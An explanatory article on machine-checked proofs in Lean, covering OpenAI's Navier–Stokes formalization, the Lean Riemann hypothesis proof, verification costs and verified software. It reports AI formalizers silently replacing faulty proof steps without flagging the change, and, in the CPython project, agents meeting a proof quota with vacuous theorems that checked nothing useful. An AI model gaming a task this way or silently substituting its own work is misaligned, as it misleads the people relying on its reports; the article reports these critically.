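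*NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's repository for the Lean code, lists two theorems about Navier–Stokes. The first concerns a fluid that fills all of space. For any positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a similar result for flows that are periodic in space. The official wording of the prize problem allows either result as an answer.

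The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the Lean code the most important part of the release, because anyone can use it to check the mathematics without trusting the company. That is true of the two theorems, whose formal statement came from the Formal Conjectures collection and so wasn't written to suit this proof.

The abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts from rest and reaches unbounded velocity in finite time. The repository's description of the two theorems includes neither detail, so a reader who wants them has to find them elsewhere in the Lean code or rely on the paper.

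### How a wrong proof becomes a right one

A month after the announcement, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, objected to treating the Lean code as a check on the paper. They distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. The first is finding a Lean proof of a given formal statement, using the written proof as a guide. The second is translating the whole text so that every definition, lemma and step keeps its meaning. Only the second tests the written argument, and it is much harder.

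Their simplest example is a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It runs roughly like this:

> The roots are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once. So the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². Both factors are at least 0, so the polynomial is too.

The theorem is true, but the proof's factorization repeats the wrong root. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the factorization in the proof gives −1. The last step is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

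Bastounis and colleagues gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean, as code that compiles. The model returned a correct proof with the roots counted properly. A Lean proof of that kind can be very short:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
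```

The second line contains the factorization, which `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, proves. The rest of the code shows that the product of a square and x + 1 is at least 0 because both factors are. `ring` would fail on the factorization from the written proof, so a faithful translation would not have compiled. A model that has to produce working code must therefore depart from the text.

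A model translating a correct proof into Lean can also produce a different correct proof. In another example, the written argument shows that a certain sum is not negative by first changing coordinates to simplify a matrix. The model's Lean version skips this step and works with the original matrix. Both arguments are sound, but Lean has checked only the model's version.

Something similar had already happened in research when the prover Aristotle formalized ChatGPT's draft proof about matching integers to multiples and silently replaced a faulty map with one that worked. Bastounis and colleagues explain why this should be common. The AI system uses the prose as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, but no step compares the code with the prose. If the written proof is wrong, the loop can end only when the system finds a different proof.

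### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. Lemma 8.6 of the paper starts with a function F of two variables that is periodic in both and has average zero. It finds the function G whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F, then bounds the derivatives of G in terms of those of F. The paper's bound on m derivatives of G uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the related Lean theorems use m + 5.

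The difference comes from adding up a series. F is a sum of waves, and each wave has a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. Leaving out constants:

- taking m derivatives of G multiplies a wave by up to |k|^m;
- recovering G from F can multiply it by a further |k|;
- if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves is at most 1/|k|^(m + 4).

So each wave contributes at most |k|^(m + 1)/|k|^(m + 4) = 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute at most about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². The sum over all r is finite, as the paper's proof requires. The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative of F.

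The paper's estimate therefore looks right, but it is stronger than the one in Lean, so the check doesn't cover it. The main theorem evidently doesn't need the stronger estimate, because the Lean proof derives the theorem from the weaker one.

The other, more fundamental mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical, where the paper bounds a term that involves the pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

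The two proofs also use different methods. The paper cites a published theorem about *Riesz transforms*, operations that help to recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same transforms together with another inequality, so checking it gives no direct evidence that the paper applied the cited theorem correctly. The First Proof referees often found faulty citations in AI-written proofs, so readers would particularly want this step checked.

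### How much the Lean check supports the paper

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem in OpenAI's paper is correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They object to using the Lean check as a substitute for peer review, and ask only that the paper go through the same review as any other.

They also write that this kind of autoformalization may offer "no confidence" in the original argument. How much confidence it offers depends on how often the translator repairs mistakes. Suppose that 100 papers prove true theorems, that 70 of the written proofs are right, and that the translator succeeds with all 70. The table shows what we can infer about a written proof from a successful Lean check, for different numbers of repairs.

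| Wrong proofs that the translator repairs, out of 30 | Papers that pass | Share of those with a right written proof |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 96% |
| 15 | 85 | 82% |
| 30 | 100 | 70% |

If the translator can repair every wrong proof, the reader's confidence in the written proof stays at 70% after a successful check. If it can repair very few, a successful check is good evidence for the paper. A successful formalization is therefore weaker evidence for the written proof when the AI prover is better, because a better prover can fix more errors or find a new proof. A system that can formalize a Millennium Prize proof within a day is probably good at repairs, so its success is weaker evidence for the 166-page proof than a struggling translator's would be.

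The Spanish science blogger Francisco Villatoro (2026) replied at length in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*. He finds the mismatches unsurprising but rejects the concession. He thinks the theorem itself is still in doubt because one conceptual error anywhere in the 423,500 lines would invalidate the proof, and he wants a funded team of mathematicians to check all the code.

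The kernel rejects a hallucinated step like any other step that doesn't follow, so it is mostly a mistake to distrust a checked proof because an AI might have hallucinated part of it. People need to read only the theorem's statement and its definitions, which came largely from a public collection and Mathlib.

Villatoro's experience of the paper is more useful. He read it twice and found the ideas convincing but the explanation incomplete in several places. He believes the paper leaves out important parts of the Lean proof. If so, readers may be unable to fill some gaps without reading the code, where the argument may differ.

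### What the undecidability theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and gives the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

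The remark, though it looks trivial, makes sense only if such an n exists. Take p = x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n there is a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. That leaves r undefined, and a faithful translator should have refused to translate the remark. Yet one natural Lean translation compiles. It uses a library function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or by convention 0 if the set is empty. So in Lean n = 0 and r = 1, and the identity holds.

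The theorem shows that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can always tell whether n exists, even one that can consult an oracle for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. The proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. More elaborate versions of the textbook example are harder still. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem at a finite level of a certain hierarchy of difficulty.

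The result shows that no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. It gives little information about how often translators make mistakes in practice. Similarly, people and AI systems prove theorems every day even though no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs. The two Navier–Stokes mismatches don't involve undefined numbers, and a person can confirm both by comparing the paper with the code.

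A translator also doesn't have to settle whether n exists. It can leave the question open, ask the author, or state existence as an assumption. Lean has another function, `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator that used `Nat.find` would get stuck at the gap in the textbook's argument, where a careful human reader would also stop.

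Experience with real texts is better evidence of the difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, about 500,000 lines in all. Meta relied mainly on other AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. For one book, Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, but a member of the Lean community who looked through them could not find an accurate one. Another looked at the algebraic geometry material and found that the system had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

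### Checking a paper lemma by lemma

A mathematician could translate the Lean proof back into prose and publish that instead. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would then have to check the new translation, just as someone has to check a translation from prose into Lean. But the new text at least starts from a proof that works, and it can expose repairs such as Aristotle's.

Comparator can also help narrow the gap. Its settings, as shown on Reservoir, include a list of theorem names, which can include more than the main theorem. Someone could state every numbered lemma of a paper in the trusted file and require the submitted code to prove them all. If the list had included the four-derivative version of Lemma 8.6, OpenAI's code would presumably have failed until someone added a proof of that estimate.

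Machine-checking every lemma would confirm that each is true as the paper states it, but not that the paper's proof of it works. Short lemmas leave less room for a true statement to have a faulty proof. However, people would have to check the formal statement of every lemma instead of one theorem, and each statement could be misformalized.

### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked in September that mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they could write an explainable proof. Levent Alpöge took this much further on November 20 when, after months of work with Claude, he published a complete Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with only a short announcement. As Torres notes, there was no written proof to compare with the formal one, so readers only had to judge the Lean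 proof.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had proposed four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four in the proof's favour.

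The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported it more than a year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, is two lines long. It requires every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, apart from 1 and the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have real part 1/2.

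The definition avoids several mistakes found in other formal statements. It writes the exceptions as −2(n + 1), so the list starts at −2 even though Lean counts n from 0. It excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one. It also treats 1/2 as a real number, so Lean doesn't round it down to 0.

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and all got the same export file, so everyone who checked the proof afterwards was checking the same thing. Buzzard advises people to compile AI-written code in a sandbox, since the code could in theory delete their files.

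For the third, the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool built into the checker con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also records that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind it match the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition in them.

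As evidence against a kernel bug, the Lean and Mathlib communities report that Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people all accepted the exported proof. Sutherland's log shows, however, that the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its types. A newer con-leche accepted it that evening.

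Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the AI model that helped write the proof. He published the files and commands, so anyone who distrusts that setup can repeat the checks without using Claude.

### What the certificate covers

The communities certified the classical Riemann hypothesis, which is about one function. News reports often described Alpöge's result as a proof of the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of related functions called L-functions. The zeta function adds up 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. A *Dirichlet L-function* gives these terms weights that follow a repeating pattern. With the weights 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, the sum begins

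> 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

and its zeros describe how the primes divide between those that leave a remainder of 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4.

Alpöge's code proves five headline theorems. One is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, and another is the corresponding claim for all Dirichlet L-functions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, the submission itself defines the statements of all except `RiemannHypothesis`. Sutherland found that all five statements matched the community's trusted file, and kernels accepted all five proofs. But the communities claim that experts vetted the statement only for the classical hypothesis. Someone who needs the generalized version should read its statement too, which takes little work because the statement builds directly on Mathlib.

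Mathematicians also use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for L-functions well beyond Dirichlet's. Alpöge's five theorems don't cover those.

### Looking for the reasons

On the day of the release, people began to work out how the proof goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a guide to the code, divides it into 14 components and describes three stages:

- The arithmetic stage shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a bound. It does so in ranges that run from some number Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.
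- The analytic stage shows that any zero to the right of the critical line would leave a trace in those ranges, which the bound rules out.
- The last stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The guide extracts the analytic stage, which two kernels checked separately with the bound from the first stage as an explicit assumption. A reader can study that stage without the rest and know that it works if the bound holds. The arithmetic stage is the difficult one. It draws on several advanced parts of number theory, and only some of its steps had been checked individually.

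Any such guide is a translation from Lean into prose and may be wrong about the code. Early accounts can be rough. The online map, for example, uses a classifier to guess each file's field of mathematics, and its guesses agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. Mistakes like these can mislead people about why the theorem is true without affecting the theorem itself.

Torres reports that Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof that flows can break down under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. It was followed by a readable but incomplete argument for Navier–Stokes flows without an external force, and then the Riemann proof. Someone who reads the incomplete argument may learn how such a proof could work without yet having good reason to believe the theorem,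 whereas a reader of the Riemann proof has strong reason to believe the theorem but little idea why it is true.

Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, released the same day, was written entirely in prose, so readers could see the reasons he offered. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems, which counted directly against the proof because the draft had no other support. Alpöge's result does not show that the draft's argument is correct. The classical Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, so any argument for it has a true conclusion, but the wrong proof about the cubic polynomial also had a true conclusion.

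### A five-page paper with a formal version

The *invariant subspace problem* is about linear operators, which generalize matrices to infinite-dimensional spaces. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, so it maps some line into itself. In infinite dimensions an operator may have no eigenvectors. One example shifts every entry of an infinite sequence of numbers one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. But this operator still maps a smaller space into itself, the space of all sequences that begin with 0. For decades nobody knew whether every bounded operator on a standard infinite-dimensional space (a separable Hilbert space) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

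*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that answers the problem in the negative by constructing a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

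The claim is also short in formal language. In Lean it could read:

```
def Counterexample : Prop :=
  ∃ T : ℓ²(ℕ, ℂ) →L[ℂ] ℓ²(ℕ, ℂ), ∀ V : Submodule ℂ ℓ²(ℕ, ℂ),
    IsClosed (V : Set ℓ²(ℕ, ℂ)) → (∀ x ∈ V, T x ∈ V) → V = ⊥ ∨ V = ⊤
```

This is the claim that there is a bounded operator T on a particular space of infinite sequences, `ℓ²(ℕ, ℂ)`, such that any closed subspace V that T maps into itself is either zero (`⊥`) or the whole space (`⊤`). If the statement allowed Hilbert spaces of any dimension, a one-dimensional space would satisfy it trivially, because its only subspaces are zero and the whole space. Someone with a little training in Lean could check for this mistake in a few minutes.

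As with Navier–Stokes, the formal version can establish the theorem without showing that the checkers accepted the paper's own steps. But a specialist can read five pages closely and judge them directly, which hardly anyone will do for 166 pages and nobody can do for 17 million lines. The specialist also sees how the counterexample works and may be able to use the idea elsewhere. If they find a gap in the paper, the theorem still holds, and the formal version is a good place to look for the missing step.

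## What each kind of checking costs

A referee can spend weeks checking a hundred-page paper. If someone has written a formal proof, a computer can do most of that work. Until recently, writing the formal proof usually took far longer than refereeing the paper.

### How much longer formal proofs are

The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof. The short Lean proof about even numbers, including its definition and statement, has about 1.8 times as many characters as the prose version. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, if a printed page has 40 lines, the factor is

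> 423,500 lines of Lean / (166 pages × 40 lines) ≈ 64.

In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow suspects that the factor is very large for theorems in computational complexity, which would explain why people have formalized so few of them. A reader replied that some Isabelle proofs about Turing machines had factors of around 1,000.

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which makes it about 2,500 times as long as Wiles's 129-page proof, but this comparison is misleading. Wiles could cite deep theorems by other people, while the Lean proof had to include proofs of the parts it needed. AI-written code can also be repetitive. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude estimates that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, because its agents proved each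 theorem in isolation.

When a formal proof was many times longer than its natural-language version, it used to take people years of extra work to write. Now that AI systems write the code and nobody has to read most of it, the extra length mainly uses computer time.

### The fall in the cost of formalizing

In 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years, enough time at that rate to formalize about a thousand textbook pages.

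The Fermat formalization took dozens of Claude agents 11 days and about six billion tokens of output, according to Anthropic. Buzzard leads a human project on the same theorem, with funding from 2024 to 2029. In those five years, it aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

A September blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares the 17 hours OpenAI took to formalize its Navier–Stokes proof with the 2005 estimate. It assumes that a research page takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page, so formalizing the paper by hand would take 166 pages × 20 × 40 hours = 132,800 hours. The post concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But this compares hours of human work with elapsed hours, and OpenAI may have run many agents at once. A reader's comment puts the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, or about 10,000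 hours of a mathematician's work. The comment gives no source, but if it is right, the cost fell by a factor of about 13.

Smaller projects need far fewer resources. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions. Taylor and a collaborator formalized two of their joint papers in Lean within a month in early 2026, when the method was still difficult and the code was very poor.

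Authors can therefore often supply a formal proof at no cost to their readers. If a paper comes without Lean code, someone who wants to check it has to either referee it or formalize it. By the commenter's figures, formalizing Navier–Stokes cost $6,000 to $12,000 a page, far more than paying a specialist to read it.

### What remains when the formal proof exists

The first job is to compile the code. Buzzard writes on the Xena Project blog that his own machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof. He succeeded after Anthropic, which wrote the proof, gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic reports that a clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on a machine of that size, or about 563 core-hours. At an assumed rental price of five cents per core-hour, that costs about $28, so a sceptic can afford to rent a machine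 instead of relying on Anthropic's.

The proof also needs upkeep. When Anthropic moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repair. Someone who only wants to check the proof once can use the old version of Lean, but that version predates the kernel fixes of July and August, so it is worth rechecking the proof with an up-to-date kernel.

Rechecking with outside kernels takes few computing resources for a library the size of Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines, but is not yet practical for the largest projects. Nanoda, with small patches to make it faster, accepted every declaration in the Fermat proof. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If the exported file grew in proportion to the code, it would exceed two terabytes for a billion lines. Lean's developers are working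 on a more compact format and on ways to recheck a project piece by piece.

People still have to read a formal theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. This may take only minutes for a theorem like Fermat's, whose statement needs no definitions beyond those in Mathlib. A reader also has to learn some Lean, but ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check the formal versions of his own papers. He already knew what those theorems were supposed to say, so someone new to the subject would need more time.

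### What refereeing costs

Estimates of how long it takes to referee a mathematics paper are rough and vary widely. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, thinks he could have AI write two papers a day on minor problems in his field and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. He says a typical such paper is 20 pages long, so he would read about five pages an hour over an eight-hour day. At the other extreme, several mathematicians examined Wiles's proof intensively for two months in 1993 before one of them asked a question that exposed the gap.

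Funding is another rough guide to what checking costs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million in money and resources to evaluating AI-produced research, including $5 million from OpenAI. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $7,000 for each of its papers, or perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. Checking a paper may take more or less than that.

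Spending more money can't quickly increase the number of experts. Craven reports that the number of mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. The number of qualified referees did not rise with it. He also expects editors to avoid asking people who produce many AI papers to referee, which leaves more work for everyone else. Mathematicians referee partly because they want others to referee their papers, but an AI system that writes papers does not referee any in return.

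Other fields have the same problem. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) describes a journal that rejected his paper unread because the journal had more submissions than it could review. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. arXiv has also decided to limit how many papers each person can submit, according to Jones (2026) in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*.

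AI reviews can take over some of the checking. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He also reports results from a search for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
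|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 61% |
| A literal gap, though the intent was clear | 28% | 22% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

The improvement could be explained by more authors checking their drafts with AI. The last figure represents only two papers, so the fall in major errors could be partly luck. If authors and reviewers use similar models, the later papers may also contain more of the errors those models miss.

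### How STOC rations its reviewers' time

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, according to its program committee's *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. With the limits in place, STOC has listed 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would read about 50, compared with 24 for 800 submissions. Outside reviewers take on some of this work.

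STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions and require authors to give their names and post their papers publicly. Because the papers are public, reviewers can use AI models without breaching confidentiality. Papers can be any length, but the committee promises only to read the first twelve pages after the title page and decides how much of the rest to read. It could therefore accept a 100-page paper without any reviewer having checked the whole proof.

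Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says reviewers don't have to watch it but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, which is much less time than reading the papers would take. The committee mainly wants to know whether authors understand their results well enough to present them.

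### A 100-page paper, checked both ways

Suppose that an AI system has written a 100-page paper and a Lean proof of its main theorem. The following assumptions allow a rough comparison:

- A referee reads one page an hour, so the prose takes 100 hours. At Craven's pace it would take 20.
- The Lean proof has as many lines per page as the Navier–Stokes proof, about 255,000 in all. If it compiles at the same rate per line as the Fermat proof, it needs about 11 core-hours, or less than an hour and a half on an eight-core computer.
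- Someone spends two hours setting up the check and looking at the results.
- The same person reads the formal statement, and every definition that isn't in Mathlib, at 20 lines an hour.

The human time for the formal proof is then

> 2 hours + (lines to read / 20).

| Lines to read | Example | Hours for the formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A statement that relies almost entirely on Mathlib | 3 |
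| 360 | | 20, the same as a fast referee |
| 1,960 | | 100, the same as a careful referee |
| 5,600 | The classification of finite simple groups | 282 |
| 10,000 | The Hodge conjecture | 502 |

When Mathlib already has the definitions, one person can check the whole formal proof in about three hours, while a careful referee needs about 100 hours to check a natural-language proof. A second check of either kind takes as long as the first.

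The advantage disappears at about 2,000 lines of new definitions. At 40 lines to a page, that is 50 pages of Lean, half the length of a 100-page paper. The definitions for the simple groups would fill 140 pages, so someone checking a paper of that length whose statement depends on them would have more Lean to read than prose. A specialist refereeing the paper would already know most of those definitions.

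The break-even point depends heavily on reading speed. If AI reviews and tests of the definitions let a person read 60 lines an hour with equal confidence, the break-even point rises to nearly 6,000 lines, and the simple groups statement takes slightly less time to check than the paper. If the definitions are so unfamiliar that a reader manages only five lines an hour, the break-even point falls to 490 lines.

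Formal checking also saves less time on short papers. At a page an hour, a five-page paper takes five hours to referee, while the formal check of a 20-line statement takes three. Most specialists would probably prefer to spend the extra two hours and learn how the proof works.

Many papers can share one set of definitions. If ten 100-page papers depend on the same 5,600 lines of definitions and each adds a 20-line statement, checking the definitions and statements takes about 310 hours, while refereeing the papers takes 1,000. This is a strong reason to have experts review definitions once and put them in a common library. But that review also depends on a limited number of experts. According to Mathlib's contribution page, more than 2,600 proposed changes were open in mid-2026.

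## Machine-checked proof applied to software and AI systems

Mathematicians can check a proof once and rely on the theorem from then on, but a program has to work every time it runs, on real machines and with whatever input it receives. A program is still a precise object, so people can prove theorems about it. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura says that a Lean program is "not that different from a definition you have in math".

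To prove that a program works, someone first has to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. The proof then applies to every input the specification covers, whereas a test shows what happens on only one.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

A sorting function should take a list of numbers and return it in increasing order. Suppose a developer specifies only that the output is in order.

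```
def InOrder (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ok : InOrder emptySort :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

`InOrder` means that, for every list `xs`, no number in the output is larger than a later one. The function `emptySort` ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so `emptySort` meets the specification and the kernel accepts the proof. The corrected specification adds a second condition:

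```
def Sorts (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing the same number of times in both. For the input [3, 1, 3], only one output meets both conditions.

| Output | In order | Rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No |
| [0, 0, 0] | Yes | No |
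| [1, 3] | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

Insertion sort is a simple program that meets `Sorts`. It sets the first number aside, sorts the rest of the list the same way, and inserts the first number where it belongs. To prove it correct, one first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list with just that number added. The rest of the proof is by induction on the length of the list. The program handles the empty list correctly, and if it sorts every list of some length correctly, it also sorts every list one number longer.

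Even `Sorts` does not limit how long the program takes. Insertion sort can need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers, so a program can meet this specification and still be too slow to use.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula proposed that anyone supplying an untrusted program should include a proof that it is safe. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, sets a safety policy, such as which parts of memory the program may use. The host then derives a logical statement from the code that, if true, means the code obeys the policy. It runs the code only if the supplied proof establishes that statement.

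The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the host works out the statement to be proved from the altered code. Either the old proof no longer fits that statement, or the altered code still obeys the policy. Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic to pass on. A filter that discards everything would also obey a policy about memory, just as `emptySort` obeys `InOrder`.

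### How well AI systems write verified programs

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager". AI agents have since become much better at such work, as results on the CLEVER benchmark show. For each of the benchmark's 161 short programming problems, an AI system must turn an English description into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification.

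In the benchmark's original 2025 test, the best systems completed every stage for only one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer agents, the best of which completed 59. It also found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. An earlier check based on automated tests had flagged only 18 problems as defective. The best agent's success rate was 96.2% on problems whose specification and other fixed parts were sound.

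Requiring a proof of equivalence doesn't fully protect against bad specifications. Two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent, so an agent can match an impossible reference by writing another impossible specification. An agent can also fail by choosing a reasonable reading of the English that differs from the reference, which happened on 13 problems.

Agents can also prove things about existing programs in other languages. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a project to do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. An AI agent copies a CPython function into Lean line by line, then compares the copy with real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. It also proves a property of the copy, and a second agent tries to find fault with the work. By November 9, the project had covered 16% of CPython, and 4,071 functions had passed.

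The work produced 418 bug reports. About 55 concern faults that let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory. Writing a proof exposes such faults because the author has to state what happens in every unusual case, such as when an object changes a dictionary that Python is still searching.

In the project's first attempt, Andrews and Zhang asked the agents to prove at least one thing about every function, and the agents did so. Every proof was correct, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a later review passed. One typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes.

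The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also pass. In one file, it accepted none of the 142 functions in the first round and 135 after five rounds. The figure of 4,071 therefore depends on both the kernel and an AI model's judgment that the theorems are worth having.

The Lean copy can also be wrong. The copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which converts data to text, assumed that requests for memory always succeed. The agents proved a theorem about the copy that did not hold for real Python, and found the mistake only by testing the theorem's claim on the original.

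### A verified program with two faults

The file compression program lean-zip shows what a proof about a program can leave out. The Lean project describes it as an autonomous AI conversion of zlib, a widely used C compression library. But *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) names Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, as lean-zip's author and reports about 660 sessions with Claude Code over two months, so the work involved a good deal of human direction.

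An early version of lean-zip's main theorem states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. lean-zip does more than that, since the project has other proofs about parts of the compression method and the program passed zlib's tests.

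The original report of the faults, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an experiment from April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked Claude to look for bugs. Claude used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many altered inputs to see whether any makes it fail. After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found two faults.

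One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of its contents, and the program requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program crash. Nobody had written a specification for this part, so no proof covered it.

The other was in Lean's runtime, which all Lean programs share. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside n + 24 bytes, but it calculates this total with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total should be

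> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which the runtime records as 23. It therefore set aside 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this fault too. A specification that made lean-zip reject impossible sizes would have stopped such files from reaching the faulty code, but other Lean programs would still have been at risk.

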